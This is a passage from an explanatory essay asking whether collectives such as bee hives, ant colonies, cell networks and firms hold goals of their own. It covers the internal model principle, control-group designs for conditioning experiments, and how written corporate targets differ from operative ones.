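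Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more substantial result, the internal model principle, in 1976. It applies to linear control systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Suppose a controller always makes the error shrink to zero for a whole class of disturbances and targets, and still does so after small changes in the properties of the system it controls. The controller must then use feedback from the controlled variable and contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances and targets.

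For a constant disturbance, the copy is very simple. Let *d* be the cooling that the weather would cause, *u* the bees' heating and *e* = *d* − *u* the remaining error. If the heating builds up for as long as any error lasts,

d*u*/d*t* = *k* × *e*

then it stops changing only when *e* is zero. In a cold spell of 5 °C, *u* rises to 5 °C and stays there. The "model" is just the ability to hold a steady value when there is no error, as a steady cold spell does. The value it holds is the 5 °C of heating, not the target of 35 °C.

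This controller doesn't do as well when the outside temperature rises and falls by 5 °C each day. If *k* is 1 per hour, the brood's temperature will still swing by about 1.3 °C in each direction. To remove that swing, the controller would need something that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

The principle doesn't apply to a colony with a loop gain of 9, which still ends up half a degree off target in a 5 °C cold spell. Neither theorem requires a target that someone could find and rewrite separately from the rest of the system. In James Watt's governor for steam engines, spinning weights rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. The engine's settling speed depends on the weights, the arms and the valve together, so in the simplest version one can't change the target without changing the machinery. A member who finds no record of a target therefore hasn't shown that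 the collective has no goal.

### Training a whole without training its parts

A collective that can learn must store something, so a member could look for a change in the collective's behaviour instead of the stored record. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Conversation between Adam Omary, Roy Baumeister, and Michael Levin*, Levin gives the example of a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Cells in its foot touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but no single cell does both, so he concludes that the memory belongs to the rat.

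The psychologist Roy Baumeister objected that the rat's brain deals with both events. Levin replied that the brain is also a collection of cells. That is true, but some of those cells receive signals connected with both the lever and the food, and their connections change as the rat learns. Even so, none of these cells could press a lever or recognise food by itself. Its signals concern levers and food only because of how the rest of the rat is connected to it.

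To find out whether an ant colony can learn in this way, an experimenter would have to keep the two events apart. She could make the north end of the nest vibrate and, a minute later, release sugar water at the south end. After many pairings, she would check whether ants gathered in the south when the north end vibrated, before any sugar arrived. Abramson and Levin recommend several control groups for experiments of this kind on unfamiliar organisms. Adapted to ants, with colonies assigned to the groups at random, they would be:

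| Group | What the colonies receive | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Paired | Vibration, then sugar | (The group that should learn) |
| Unpaired | Vibration and sugar at separate times | General excitement from receiving both |
| Vibration only | Vibration | A response that grows with repeated vibration |
| Sugar only | Sugar | A habit of waiting where food appears |
| Neither | Nothing | Changes due to time or handling |

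If the paired colonies have a trial every ten minutes, Abramson and Levin would give the unpaired colonies either a vibration (*V*) or sugar (*S*) every five minutes, in the order *V S S V S V V S*. The vibrations then come 15, 10 and 5 minutes apart, an average of ten, so both groups feel them equally often.

As a further check, the experimenter could train the same colonies with two vibrations, a fast one that comes before sugar and a slow one that doesn't. A colony that has learned should respond only to the fast one. If the experimenter then gives sugar after the slow one instead, the colony should gradually switch to responding to that one.

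None of this would show that the memory belongs to the colony. Ants pass liquid food from mouth to mouth, so an ant that felt the vibration in the north might soon taste sugar and learn the connection herself. To check for this, the experimenter would have to mark, track and test individual ants, and could then move the trained colony into a clean nest. If the response vanished, the memory may have been stored in a scent trail. If the response survived, the experimenter could mix workers from several trained colonies, if they tolerated one another. The response should then weaken if the memory depended on particular contacts between workers, but not if each worker carried it.

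Levin says on the podcast that his group once tried to train an ant colony in this sense, but they never finished the project and the result was inconclusive. He also knew of no one who had tried to train a human group as a whole.

There is more work on networks of molecules. In 2021, Surama Biswas, Santosh Manicka, Erik Hoel and Levin reported several kinds of memory in computer models of gene networks. To test for conditioning, they paired a stimulus that triggered a response with one that didn't, then applied the second alone. In some of the models, the second stimulus now triggered the response. The equations hadn't changed, but the pairing had moved the network into a different stable state. Levin and Resnik cite such work when they write that it is possible to train molecular pathways inside cells. However, the 2021 results are predictions from models, and a move between stable states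 is again a kind of switch.

Living cells can carry a circuit of this type if someone builds it. In 2014, Haoqian Zhang and colleagues gave the bacterium *E. coli* a set of genes that made it respond to a chemical only after it had been exposed to that chemical together with another. Each bacterium switched all at once, and the population's response rose gradually as more of them switched. If each round of training switches a fifth of the remaining cells, for example, the response rises from 20 to 36 to 49 per cent. Someone who measured only the population would see a smooth learning curve, even though no single cell learned gradually. A collective's learning curve therefore isn't enough to show that the memory belongs to the whole.

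### A fragment of the record

A member may carry part of the record and still be unable to read it. Suppose the cells at the front of a normal flatworm are at −30 millivolts and those at the back are at −50, while in a cryptic worm both ends are at −30. (These voltages are invented.) A cell at the front is part of the pattern, but it is at −30 in both worms, so it can't tell from its own voltage which kind of worm it is in. Even a cell that could measure both ends would have to see many worms cut and regrown to learn what the difference leads to.

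A hive's target temperature may be spread out in a similar way. In 2004, Julia Jones and colleagues found that colonies with many fathers kept their brood at a steadier temperature than colonies with only one. Workers with different fathers tended to start fanning at different temperatures, so a genetically varied colony responds gradually as the nest warms. If one bee starts to fan at 36 °C, that threshold is her part of the stored target. She could know it exactly and still not know where the colony's temperature will settle, because that also depends on the other workers' thresholds.

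She also has little power to change it. If the colony's target were the average of 10,000 workers' thresholds, raising her own by 1 °C would raise it by only 0.0001 °C. A beekeeper could change it much more by replacing half the workers with bees that start to fan at a higher temperature. If the brood then settled at a higher temperature and the colony defended that temperature against both heat and cold, the thresholds would be a good candidate for where the target is stored. But the beekeeper would have changed the colony's target by changing its members, so the result couldn't show whether the colony has a goal distinct from theirs.

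### Targets that anyone can read

Employees have an advantage over bees and cells because firms write their targets down. A clerk at a delivery company can read in the annual plan that 90 per cent of parcels should arrive on time, but the company may not be working towards this. In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal plans and procedures because outsiders expect them, and keep them separate from the daily work. The target may be in the plan to satisfy investors, regulators or customers.

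A firm can also have several written targets that conflict. The American bank Wells Fargo said that it wanted to satisfy its customers' financial needs, but it also pressed its staff to reach a goal of eight products per household. In 2016, regulators reported that employees had opened about two million accounts that customers might not have authorised. Anyone at the bank could have read both targets, but employees' behaviour under pressure showed that the product target had more influence on sales.

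The delivery clerk can look for similar conflicts. Suppose that in a snowstorm the company can deliver 90 per cent of parcels on time only by paying £40,000 in overtime. If it instead stays within its budget and lets punctuality fall to 70 per cent, and does the same in the next three storms, it is defending its budget more strongly than its punctuality.

An experiment would be better still, because in a firm it is possible to change the written target separately from everything else. Suppose the company has 40 depots, each with 80 per cent of its parcels on time, and assigns them at random to four equal groups. The results might look like this:

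| Change at the depot | Parcels on time afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Written target raised to 90% | 81% |
| Managers' bonuses tied to 90% | 89% |
| Both | 90% |

With these invented figures, the written target has almost no effect and the bonus scheme has a large one, so the bonus scheme is the better candidate for the record that guides the depots. If it does guide them, the depots should also work to maintain the new level, for example by hiring extra vans when their own break down.

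This still wouldn't distinguish the company's goal from the managers' wish for a bonus or the aims of the director who designed the scheme. To do that, the clerk would have to see whether the company kept delivering its parcels on time after the director left and the bonuses ended.
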